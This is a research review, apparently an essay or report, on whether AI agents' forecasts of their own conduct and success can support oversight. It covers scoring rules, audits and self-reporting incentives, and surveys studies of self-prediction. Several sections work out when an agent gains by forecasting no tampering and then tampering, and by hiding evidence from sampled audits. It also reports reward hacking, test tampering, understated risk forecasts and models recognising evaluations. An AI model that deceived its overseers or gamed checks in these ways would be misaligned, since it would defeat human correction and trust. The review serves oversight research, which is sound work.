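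Whether a trained model would report 20% or 27.5% depends on how it learned to forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training which moves each forecast towards the observed outcome, while treating the outcome as fixed, leads towards self-consistent forecasts. Training that also rewards a forecast for its effect on the outcome leads to the forecast that scores best. Hudson lists ways an incentive to influence the outcome could arise unintentionally. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best in use.

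### When the forecaster controls the outcome

An agent forecasting its own conduct can have much more influence over the outcome than a bank or a hospital has. If it fully controls whether it tampers, it can forecast 0% and refrain, or forecast 100% and tamper, and the Brier penalty is zero either way. An agent that always predicted tampering and then tampered would be perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can shape outcomes while no efficient test can tell their predictions from the truth, so accuracy does not prove that a predictor is valuable.

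*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) analyses people who are paid for predicting their own actions. In its example, a worker must state how likely she is to take a photograph by day or by night before she knows the weather. She prefers daytime if it is sunny and night if it rains, and has no preference if it is cloudy. The chance of rain is 10%. With a strictly proper reward of up to 5 units, her best plan is to state 90% for daytime and take the photograph at night only if it rains.

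If the maximum reward rises to 10 units, she states 100% and goes in the daytime even when it rains and working at night would be worth 8 units to her. The larger reward makes her more predictable by making her ignore the weather. Oka and colleagues prove that a strictly proper reward always leads an optimal planner to a forecast that she will want to fulfil, and that other rewards sometimes do not.

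This could help oversight because a forecast of 0% would work as a promise. Suppose tampering is worth *v* to the agent, in the same units as the Brier penalty, and the agent can tamper even under scrutiny that lowers its payoff by 0.20. If *v* is 0.10, the agent does best to promise not to tamper and keep its promise. If *v* is 0.50, it does best to announce that it will tamper and then do it. The overseer then at least has a warning and can try to block the attempt.

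If the overseer blocks tampering that the agent predicts, the agent has no reason to predict it. It can behave, or it can forecast a 0% chance of tampering and then tamper. The false forecast incurs a Brier penalty of 1, but only if the overseer detects the tampering. If the overseer randomly audits 5% of runs, the expected penalty is 0.05, so an agent that gains 0.50 from tampering will forecast 0% and tamper. The agent can also make its forecast look correct by hiding the evidence.

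A promise also has to cover both special-casing and edits to test files. Developers have to train the forecast and the later run together and score the forecast against what happened. Otherwise, the agent gains nothing by making its forecast come true.

The same incentive can encourage harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that an internal prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward employees for sabotaging the launch. They describe proper scoring rules that avoid such incentives but require higher payments. For the agent, adding a penalty of at least 1 whenever it tampers, regardless of its forecast, would remove the incentive. The rule would stay proper, and a higher risk of tampering would always lower the agent's expected score. But overseers can penalize only the tampering they detect, so a larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide its tampering.

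### Ignorance, habit and deliberate misstatement

An agent with a true risk of 30% might report 20% because it lacks the information to give a better estimate. This explanation assumes nothing about its goals. Its errors could go in either direction, and they should be about as large for harmless habits, such as how often it comments its code, as for misconduct. Records of past runs, a look at the test file before forecasting, or training on measured outcomes would help. Stronger incentives would not, because the agent is already reporting its best estimate.

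The agent may instead have learned to give flattering answers about itself. Developers train assistants on examples and ratings that favour a helpful, harmless character, and such a character may tend to give reassuring forecasts. The agent would then not need any aim concerning oversight, and might have no estimate of its true risk. Its forecasts of misconduct would be too low on average, but the error should not depend much on what the overseer does with the answer. An overseer who had checked enough runs could correct for this error, and developers could retrain the model on its actual record. Released models make stock claims to be harmless, which fits this explanation but does not rule out others.

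An agent can deliberately misstate its risk only if it has some estimate of its true risk, wants something that scrutiny would obstruct, understands that its answer affects the scrutiny, and is willing to mislead. Better self-knowledge would only make such an agent's misstatements more precise. Corrections based on past runs may also fail, because the agent can understate its risk by more once it learns that overseers adjust its estimates upward. Overseers would have to change what the agent gains from understating its risk or rely on evidence it does not control.

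Comparing forecasts with and without consequences can help distinguish habit from intent. If the agent forecasts 20% both when the answer determines how closely it is monitored and when nobody will act on it, habit or ignorance is more likely than intent. If it instead forecasts 30% when nobody will act on the answer, the 10-point difference suggests that it is responding to the consequences. This evidence is imperfect because the agent may not believe that the answer has no consequences, and a learned habit may also produce different forecasts when the question is worded differently.

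An agent whose forecasts fit the formula *p* = *q* − *c*/2 may not be understating its risk on purpose. If reviewed runs earn less reward in training, the training can lower the agent's forecasts without the agent working out why lower forecasts earn more reward. The resulting habit would bias forecasts in the same direction and by the same amount as a calculated misstatement. Developers could correct the bias from records, but it would return if they kept training with the same rewards.

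### What people gain by reporting themselves

Law enforcement has a similar problem, since authorities cannot examine everyone and offenders know more about their own conduct than the authorities do. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) compares two options for an offender, who can report the violation and pay a certain, smaller fine, or stay silent and risk an examination and a larger one. If the authority examines 5% of people and fines the offenders it finds $10,000, silence costs an offender $500 on average. An offender who cares only about the average cost will report if the fine for reporting is $500 or less.

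Setting the smaller fine at exactly $500 leaves deterrence unchanged, because breaking the rule still costs $500 on average. It also saves work, because the authority no longer has to examine people who report themselves. If one person in ten breaks the rule, the authority can skip a tenth of its examinations. It must still examine some of the people who stay silent, because otherwise no one would have a reason to report themselves and pay even a small fine. Kaplow and Shavell give several legal examples, including US sentencing guidelines that treat organisations more harshly if they fail to report their offences.

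If a company audits 5% of its agents' runs, the penalty for hidden misconduct would have to be at least 20 times what the agent loses by disclosing it to discourage hiding it. If reviewers recognise only half the misconduct they read, the penalty would have to be at least 40 times that loss. This reasoning applies better to self-reports than to self-forecasts, because an agent that forecasts a 30% risk of misconduct has not yet done anything wrong.

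Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested how people report on themselves in a field experiment with the Danish tax system. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half of more than 40,000 tax filers. The next year, random groups from both halves received letters threatening an audit. People evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, reported, and on 37% of the rest (Kleven and colleagues, 2010, working paper). Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%.

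*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low overall rate of tax evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. People were not randomly assigned to types of income, so some of the difference between types may reflect who earns each one. The evidence on deterrence is stronger because the audits and letters were randomly assigned. People who had been audited reported more income the next year. The letters also raised reported income, especially when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

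For agents, the closest equivalent to an employer's report is a record that the agent cannot edit, such as a log of its commands or a copy of the original tests. The Danish results suggest that such records would do more to keep an agent's reports accurate than asking it to be honest. But they cover only what has already happened, so they can't be used to check a forecast before the run. Even afterwards, one honest run does not prove that a 20% forecast was too low or too high.

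Penalties also work differently on models than on taxpayers. A taxpayer keeps the money and fears losing it, but a deployed model may have no lasting stake in its reward, and a penalty usually affects it only if developers use the run in further training. That training changes the model's behaviour directly, whether or not the model fears the penalty. If developers penalise an agent for misconduct it has disclosed, the training may teach it to misbehave less, to disclose less, or both. An agent may also lack an accurate estimate of its own risk, whereas taxpayers usually know their income.

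Overseers have an advantage over tax auditors because developers can run copies of an agent on the same task many times, while an auditor can't rerun a taxpayer's year. With a hundred runs, they could estimate a 30% risk to within about nine percentage points and might see whether the agent's forecast was too low. This works less well if the agent recognises the repeated runs as tests.

### Changing the incentives

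Random audits give overseers outcomes that do not depend on the forecast, and they make it riskier to hide misconduct. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model in which forecasts influence outcomes. The expected audit penalty grows with the gap between the forecast and the original chance. Suppose this chance is 30% and each forecast moves the true chance halfway towards the forecast. With the Brier score and a squared audit penalty, the optimal forecast is 20% when the penalty has weight 1 and 29% when it has weight 10. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper scoring rule, except in special cases such as an original chance of 50%.

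In this model, a flat payment combined with the audit penalty restores honesty, because the forecaster gains nothing from making outcomes more predictable. It does not restore honesty when the agent also faces a cost of scrutiny, which Chan leaves out. With *c* = 0.20 and an audit penalty of weight 10, an agent with a 30% risk would still report 29%. Chan also asks how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and notes that the audit requires some knowledge of the true chance.

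An overseer could also seal some forecasts, choosing the level of scrutiny at random and opening the forecast only after the run. If it scores only the sealed forecasts, the agent cannot improve its score by changing its own scrutiny, so it no longer has the reason to say 27.5% that it had in the deterrence example. An agent that controls its conduct could still make its forecast come true. Scrutiny on the other runs also still counts against the agent. If the overseer seals 5% of forecasts and scores them at the normal weight, an agent with *c* = 0.20 does best by saying 0%, because its forecasts are rarely scored. If the overseer scores the sealed forecasts at 20 times the normal weight, the agent does best by saying about 20%, which is still ten points too low.

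A more direct remedy is to ensure that the agent loses nothing by being scrutinized. Reviewers could reward the same work equally whether or not they examined it, and a forecast of high risk could lead to closer review without reducing the agent's permissions. If *c* is zero and the forecast does not change the outcome, an honest forecast is again optimal under the Brier score. An agent that aims to tamper would still have a reason to avoid review, because reviewers might stop it.

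Overseers can easily reward disclosure too much. A bonus of 0.20 times the stated risk would lead an agent with a 30% risk to report 40%, giving reviewers more false alarms. If the bonus for self-reporting misconduct outweighed the penalty for it, an agent would gain by misbehaving and confessing. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting a penalty for disclosure that is smaller than the expected penalty for concealment. Developers have also experimented with confession training, which rewards honest self-reports separately from the task.

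Overseers could instead ask a forecaster that has no stake in how closely the agent is monitored, such as a person or a separately trained model. A reward for accuracy could still lead that forecaster to steer the outcome. Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how far it beats the other. If one makes the outcome more predictable, both predict better and neither gains an advantage. In the deterrence example, if the average of two forecasts sets the level of monitoring, both forecasters do best by predicting 20%. When Hudson trained models this way in a toy environment, their predictions became more accurate and they could unlearn manipulative behaviour.

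Hudson's main proof covers forecasts that depend on what the decision-maker does, such as "30% without review and 5% with it", and assumes that the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Competition between the forecasters does not cancel a shared interest in avoiding scrutiny. If both are copies of the agent, each loses *c* = 0.20 times their average forecast, and that average does not affect their conduct, then each does best by forecasting 25% when the true risk is 30%. Unrelated forecasters would avoid this bias, but their forecasts would lack anything that only the agent can know about itself.

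## Asking released models how they will behave

Studies of whether released models can predict their own behavior have produced very different results, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked and what they compared the answers with. In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse a request 95.7% of the time. In another, models' predictions of their own behavior were almost unrelated to what they did.

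### Forecasting rates across situations

Blandfort and Pawar ran the broadest test, with nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning on and with it off. Eight of the evaluations measure conduct, such as giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools or breaking an airline's rules to please a customer. The ninth measures factual knowledge, so predicting its result is closer to forecasting success than conduct.

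Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour in each of several conditions. In the test of whether the model gives in when challenged, each condition is an academic subject such as law. The researchers ask 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, insist after each correct answer that another option is right, and count how often the model abandons its answer. They also ask the model to predict this rate, then correlate the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if all its predicted rates are too low.

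Measured rates are noisy. Over 20 questions, a model that truly gives in 30% of the time will often show 20% or 40%, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar simulated this noise to estimate the highest correlation any forecaster could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out combinations of model and evaluation where noise outweighed the real differences between conditions, or where the model never showed the behaviour.

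They also guarded against picking a wording that scored best by chance. For eight of the evaluations, they tuned the questions on one set of conditions and then froze the wording. They then wrote down 13 expected results and scored a separate set of conditions once. Nine expectations held, one held in part and three failed. The table gives the average correlations on that separate set.

| Forecaster | Information | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
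|---|---|---:|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
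| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| None: average measured behaviour of other models | Their rates in the same conditions | +0.53 |

For a single set of forecasts, a correlation of 0.24 would account for about 6% of the variation in the measured rates, and 0.53 for about 28%. The models forecast much better when they saw the exact items, but their forecasts still reached only 27% of the noise ceiling in the median case. The generic question did about as well with the same items, so asking about "you" did not detectably improve the forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4, as an outsider, also made better forecasts from a model's own record than the model itself did.

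The +0.35 figure for other models' answers needs careful interpretation, because averaging several forecasts removes some of their individual errors. When Blandfort and Pawar compared single forecasters, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the answers drew on the model's knowledge of itself, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

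Other models' measured behaviour gave the best forecast, but an overseer can use it only if someone has already tested other models in the same situations. Self-forecasts are most attractive where no such tests exist. The generic question is a fairer comparison in those cases, because it needs no measurements and takes no more effort than asking the model about itself.

A model's poor forecast of its own behaviour means little if all models behave alike, because there is then nothing specific to that model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in factual knowledge was specific to a model, compared with about 97% on the airline rules. Self-knowledge had the most room to help on the airline rules, where other models' behaviour did not predict a model's own (correlation −0.09). But self-forecasts made from the exact test items had a correlation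 of only +0.11 with behaviour. This is weak evidence either way, because each model had just seven test conditions and saw only the start of a long conversation.

One result offers modest evidence that self-forecasts can add information. When models were shown the exact items, their forecasts still had a correlation of +0.12 with their own behaviour after accounting for other models' behaviour (95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). Some of this correlation may come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge. Forecasts made from a description alone added nothing detectable.

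The study found no clear advantage for frontier models over smaller ones. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation between models' self-forecasts from a description and their actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to rule out any advantage above 0.05, one of their three expectations that failed. An improvement of 0.17 would be substantial from a starting point near zero, so the result leaves open whether more capable models forecast themselves better. The researchers also trained some models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed the behaviour they were learning to predict.

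### A bias towards flattering answers

Models also gave more favorable forecasts for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 11 to 19 points). When they could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is better, they rated themselves 7 points above agents in general when working from a description. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had correctly predicted in advance that self-forecasts would be too low on average.

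With a gap of this size, a coding agent might estimate the risk of tampering at 30% for agents in general but 15% for itself, and so avoid a review triggered at 20%. Adding 15 points to every forecast would not fix this, because models often understate their risk by answering exactly zero. PropensityBench tests whether an agent will use a forbidden tool under growing pressure. Given a description, every model forecast 0% in every condition, while the measured rates averaged about 42% among the models that ever used such a tool.

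Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that "would you" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question invites an estimate of frequency. In 27% of paired answers to the same items, the model gave zero for itself and a higher number for agents in general, while only 3% showed the reverse. Describing the misconduct more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast of its own reward hacking fell from 75% to zero with a version of the question that described this as picking a wrong answer for points.

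These results are consistent with models having learned to describe themselves flatteringly, but they do not rule out deliberate misstatement. The researchers tried to get around any reluctance to admit to particular acts by asking models only how many items on a list applied to them. The counts had no detectable relation to behaviour either, which suggests that reluctance was not the only problem.

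The generic question reduces the bias of asking about "you" but is not more accurate overall. When forecasting from a description, models missed the measured rate by an average of 25 points in self-forecasts and 27 in generic forecasts. On reward hacking, self-forecasts were more flattering but also more accurate, averaging 2 points too low while generic forecasts averaged 31 points too high.

### Predicting refusals

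Gondil had four models read one request at a time, predict whether they would refuse it, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests cover ten topics, including weapons and fraud, and range from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request has two paraphrases. The boundary columns cover requests that a model refused some of the time, and the last two columns cover predictions made with the top confidence rating.

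| Model | Accuracy | Boundary, usually answered | Boundary, usually refused | Accuracy at top confidence | Share at top confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Gondil did not test how well an outside baseline, such as another model, a generic question or a simple classifier, could predict the same refusals. The five harm levels that Gondil assigned to the requests can provide a rough baseline. Models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones (level 4). If they also answered everything below level 3 and refused everything at level 5, always predicting "answer" would be right about 74% of the time, and predicting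 refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time.

That simple rule would match Claude Sonnet 4 and beat GPT-5.2 and Llama. The comparison is approximate because refusal rates differ between models, but it suggests that most of the accuracy could come from recognising harmful requests. Self-forecasts may still help with harder requests. At level 4, Sonnet 4 was right 79.3% of the time, while always predicting refusal would be right 57% of the time if Gondil's figure holds for Sonnet 4.

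Accuracy near the boundary should also be compared with a baseline of about 67%. With three versions of each request, a model that sometimes refuses will usually have refused one or two of them, so someone who knew the more common response to each request could always predict it and be right about two-thirds of the time. The Claude models did somewhat better than this at the boundary, and GPT-5.2 did about the same. Llama did about the same on requests it usually refused, but clearly worse on those it usually answered. The sharp fall in accuracy therefore partly reflects behaviour that is hard for anyone to predict. With only three versions, it is also almost impossible to observe a refusal rate near 50%, so Gondil's finding of very few such requests is not strong evidence that they are rare.

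Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings would help a reviewer find its errors. Its 98.3% accuracy at top confidence implies about 80% accuracy on the remaining 15% of forecasts, so a reviewer who checked only those would find errors far more often than among the top-rated ones. Llama's ratings would direct a reviewer to the wrong forecasts, because it was 76.3% accurate at top confidence and, by the same arithmetic, about 94% accurate when less confident. GPT-5.2 gave its top rating to 80% of its wrong forecasts, so a reviewer who checked only the others would also miss most of its errors.

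In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse and then answered. An overseer who didn't test the requests the model said it would refuse could therefore miss some that it would help with. Measured accuracy can also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another, as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed.

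Judging a given request may also be easier for a model than thinking of one it would refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would itself refuse. This produced far fewer usable questions than generating candidates from a few examples and testing them. A developer looking for unknown weak points needs the model to think of the requests itself.

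### Preferences as a guide to conduct

Overseers could instead ask what a model prefers and infer how it will act. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients and turned the choices into a ranking. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the stated preferences were consistent.

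In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models were also more likely to refuse to advise when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. But asking a model which recipient it prefers is very similar to asking it which one a user should support. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

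The link was much weaker when Slama and colleagues measured how well models worked. They told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. The largest effect was a change from 88.9% to 89.5% correct. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no effect, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

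*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also describes a gap between preferences and behaviour. Rankings fitted to the choices of seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of further choices correctly. This consistency makes it easy to predict what a model will choose when asked again, but an overseer worried about deliberate underperformance needs to know how well the model will do its work.

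The reasons models gave for refusing were also an imperfect guide. In the reading task, some refusals cited a rule against cheating even though the pattern of refusals followed the model's preferences. Slama and colleagues measured correlations, so their results don't show whether the preferences caused the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this kind of study also lacks a forecast made without consulting the model, for comparison. If most models prefer the same recipients, one model's ranking might predict another's advice almost as well as that model's own ranking.

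### Explanations that help an observer predict

A model has less to do when it explains an answer than when it forecasts its own behavior. It describes why it gave one answer, and someone else uses the description to predict its next one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). For example, a model might read a patient's details, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers then picked another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, such as age and cholesterol. A second model saw the original question and answer, and predicted the first model's answer for the new record, both with and without seeing the explanation.

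Five predictor models repeated this for 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest possible improvement, which gives about 35% for GPT-5.2 (9.6 out of 27.5 points) and 11% to 37% across all the models.

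Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7% to 4.3% of the possible improvement, which is some evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. If predictors were right about 72% of the time without help, the model's own explanation would add only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy over a substitute.

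The benefit also depends on how strong the predictor is. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 to 12, so an overseer with a capable monitor should expect a smaller gain than one with a weak monitor. Without explanations, all five predictors too often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same, and the explanations reduced this error.

Some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the models whose rates the researchers list individually. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, providing 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% on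 diabetes records.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites another study with positive results, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used human observers as well as model judges. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models, as released, did not help five other models predict what would change the behaviour. The five models included Claude Opus 4.8, so weak observers cannot fully explain the result. Oversight usually concerns such behaviour more than yes-or-no judgements about patient records.

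### Why the results differ

Gondil's requests differ from one another much more obviously than Blandfort and Pawar's conditions do. A model can correctly predict most of its refusals by telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of giving in, it has to tell the subjects where it gives in often from those where it does so less often, and few people could guess the order. Gondil's boundary requests are the closest equivalent, and accuracy on them was also much lower.

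Predicting a response to one prompt may also be easier than predicting a rate. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model reads a request and considers whether it would refuse, some of the processing that produces the refusal may already take place. A rate covers many prompts, so considering one isn't enough to predict it. Their results partly support this hypothesis. Giving models a detailed account of how an evaluation worked did not improve their self-forecasts, but showing them the items one at a time and averaging their answers did. The second method also improved the generic forecasts, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

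Refusals often follow rules that developers teach explicitly. The same training can teach a model to refuse requests for hate speech and to say that it refuses them. No similar rule covers whether it gives in more on law or on chemistry. Gondil's results for Claude fit this explanation. Accuracy was 98.9% to 100% on hate speech and lower on weapons, where harmless questions about history or chemistry resemble dangerous ones. The GPT-5.2 results fit less well, because accuracy was lowest on hate speech, at 82.2%. When a rule is clear and widely shared, an outsider can use it to predict the model's behavior, so asking the model is less useful.

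Much of the remaining disagreement between these studies comes from their different baselines. Blandfort and Pawar report that most of their own positive correlations failed at least one comparison, such as with the generic question or other models' answers. Gondil's accuracy figures and Slama and colleagues' correlations have not been tested against those baselines. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the benefit specific to the model was small. Together, these studies give little reason to prefer the model under review as the source of a forecast.

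### If the model recognises the test

All these studies compare a model's statements with its behaviour in tests, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Its forecast could then be accurate for the test and wrong for deployment, or the reverse. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models suspected they were being evaluated. Slama and colleagues note that their models may have thought the prompts were part of research. They also kept the models' written reasoning to a minimum, which left less text in which such a suspicion could appear.

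The problem is worst for the safest-looking models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose blackmail, leaking or lethal inaction in Blandfort and Pawar's scenarios, across 24 conditions with 20 samples each. A forecast of zero would have been correct in every condition, even if the models refrained only because they recognised a well-known public test and would act differently in real use. The researchers had to exclude these results from their correlations because the rates did not vary, and their controls could not detect whether a model had recognised the test.

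None of the studies used the forecasts to decide how closely to watch a model. Blandfort and Pawar varied the incentives in some of their questions, but could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Most of the studies asked for the forecast in one conversation and tested the behaviour in another. An agent that forecasts its risk and then starts work in the same conversation can see its own forecast, which may change what it does.

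## Asking models whether they will succeed

Overseers can also ask a model whether it will succeed at a task. A company could assign a person the tasks that an agent predicts it will fail, or let the agent work unattended only on tasks where it predicts it will do well. Developers could ask a model which dangerous abilities it has, such as finding security holes, when deciding which ones to test for. Researchers can check these predictions more easily than predictions of misconduct, because many tasks have a known answer or an automatic test.

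Which error is more harmful depends on how the prediction is used. An agent that overestimates itself keeps tasks a person should have taken, while one that underestimates itself only wastes that person's time by handing over tasks it could have done. When developers use predictions to choose tests, underestimation is worse, because they may skip the test for an ability the model wrongly predicts it lacks.

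### From quiz questions to coding tasks

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with model size, and the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

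Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives that it will answer a question correctly, before any answer is proposed. Only P(IK) is a forecast, and they trained models to produce it. A model trained on trivia could partly tell which mathematics, coding and story-completion questions it would get right, but its probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose, as it should, when the prompt included a useful source or a hint.

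Most of these models had learned only to predict text, and the researchers read the probabilities directly from the models' outputs. Overseers today usually ask a chat assistant to write down its chance of success as a percentage, for a task that may take an agent dozens of steps. Bigger and newer models are not reliably better at making these predictions.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at giving higher forecasts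 to the tasks they could solve. Claude was the only family in which stronger models were less overconfident and apparently better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. Even so, most Claude models were worse at making this distinction than several Llama and GPT models.

The baseline here is guessing, an AUROC of 0.5, which is easy to beat. Some tasks are hard for every model, so a model could beat guessing with only a general sense of what makes code difficult.

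### Whether experience corrects overconfidence

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts, one after another. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could see its earlier contracts and results. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

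After eight contracts, every model still predicted an average chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts, about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. If a model accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't, it earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract, so a model that already ranks tasks fairly well can profit just by accepting fewer of them. An overseer could make the same correction by raising the threshold for letting the agent proceed.

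This experiment provides little evidence about self-knowledge in particular. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. Another model's record of which tasks it had solved would therefore have been enough to identify every contract worth accepting.

Agents' predictions often did not improve during longer tasks, even though the agents gained more evidence about their progress. In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in software projects. The models could make up to 70 tool calls and had to give an updated estimate of their chance of success after each one. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked,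 and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' forecasts got better at separating future successes from failures in the early steps, then got worse than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, but by the late steps it was high on both. An overseer who stepped in only when such an agent's confidence fell might not do so before it submitted a bad fix. Several Sonnet models' estimates improved when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work. Models that reasoned before acting forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

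### Being right and being consistent

Training can make forecasts of success much more accurate, but the trained model may not be predicting quite what its developers wanted. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on topics left out of the training. The average correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of the gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers first asked the models to state their confidence as a number but read the later forecasts from a trained add-on.

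Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They define consistency as how concentrated the model's probabilities are on any one option, whether right or wrong. Consistency equals 1 − *H*/ln *M*, where *M* is the number of options (four in these examples) and *H* is the entropy, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the options' probabilities *p*.

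| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50% on the right option, 50% on one wrong option | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A forecaster that tracks consistency does well on the first three rows but fails badly on the last, because it cannot distinguish whether an answer the model would give nearly every time is right or wrong.

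On medical questions, the forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It often gave high forecasts for questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, while the held-out medical topics were quite different. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' forecasts again tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the test questions, forecasts tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

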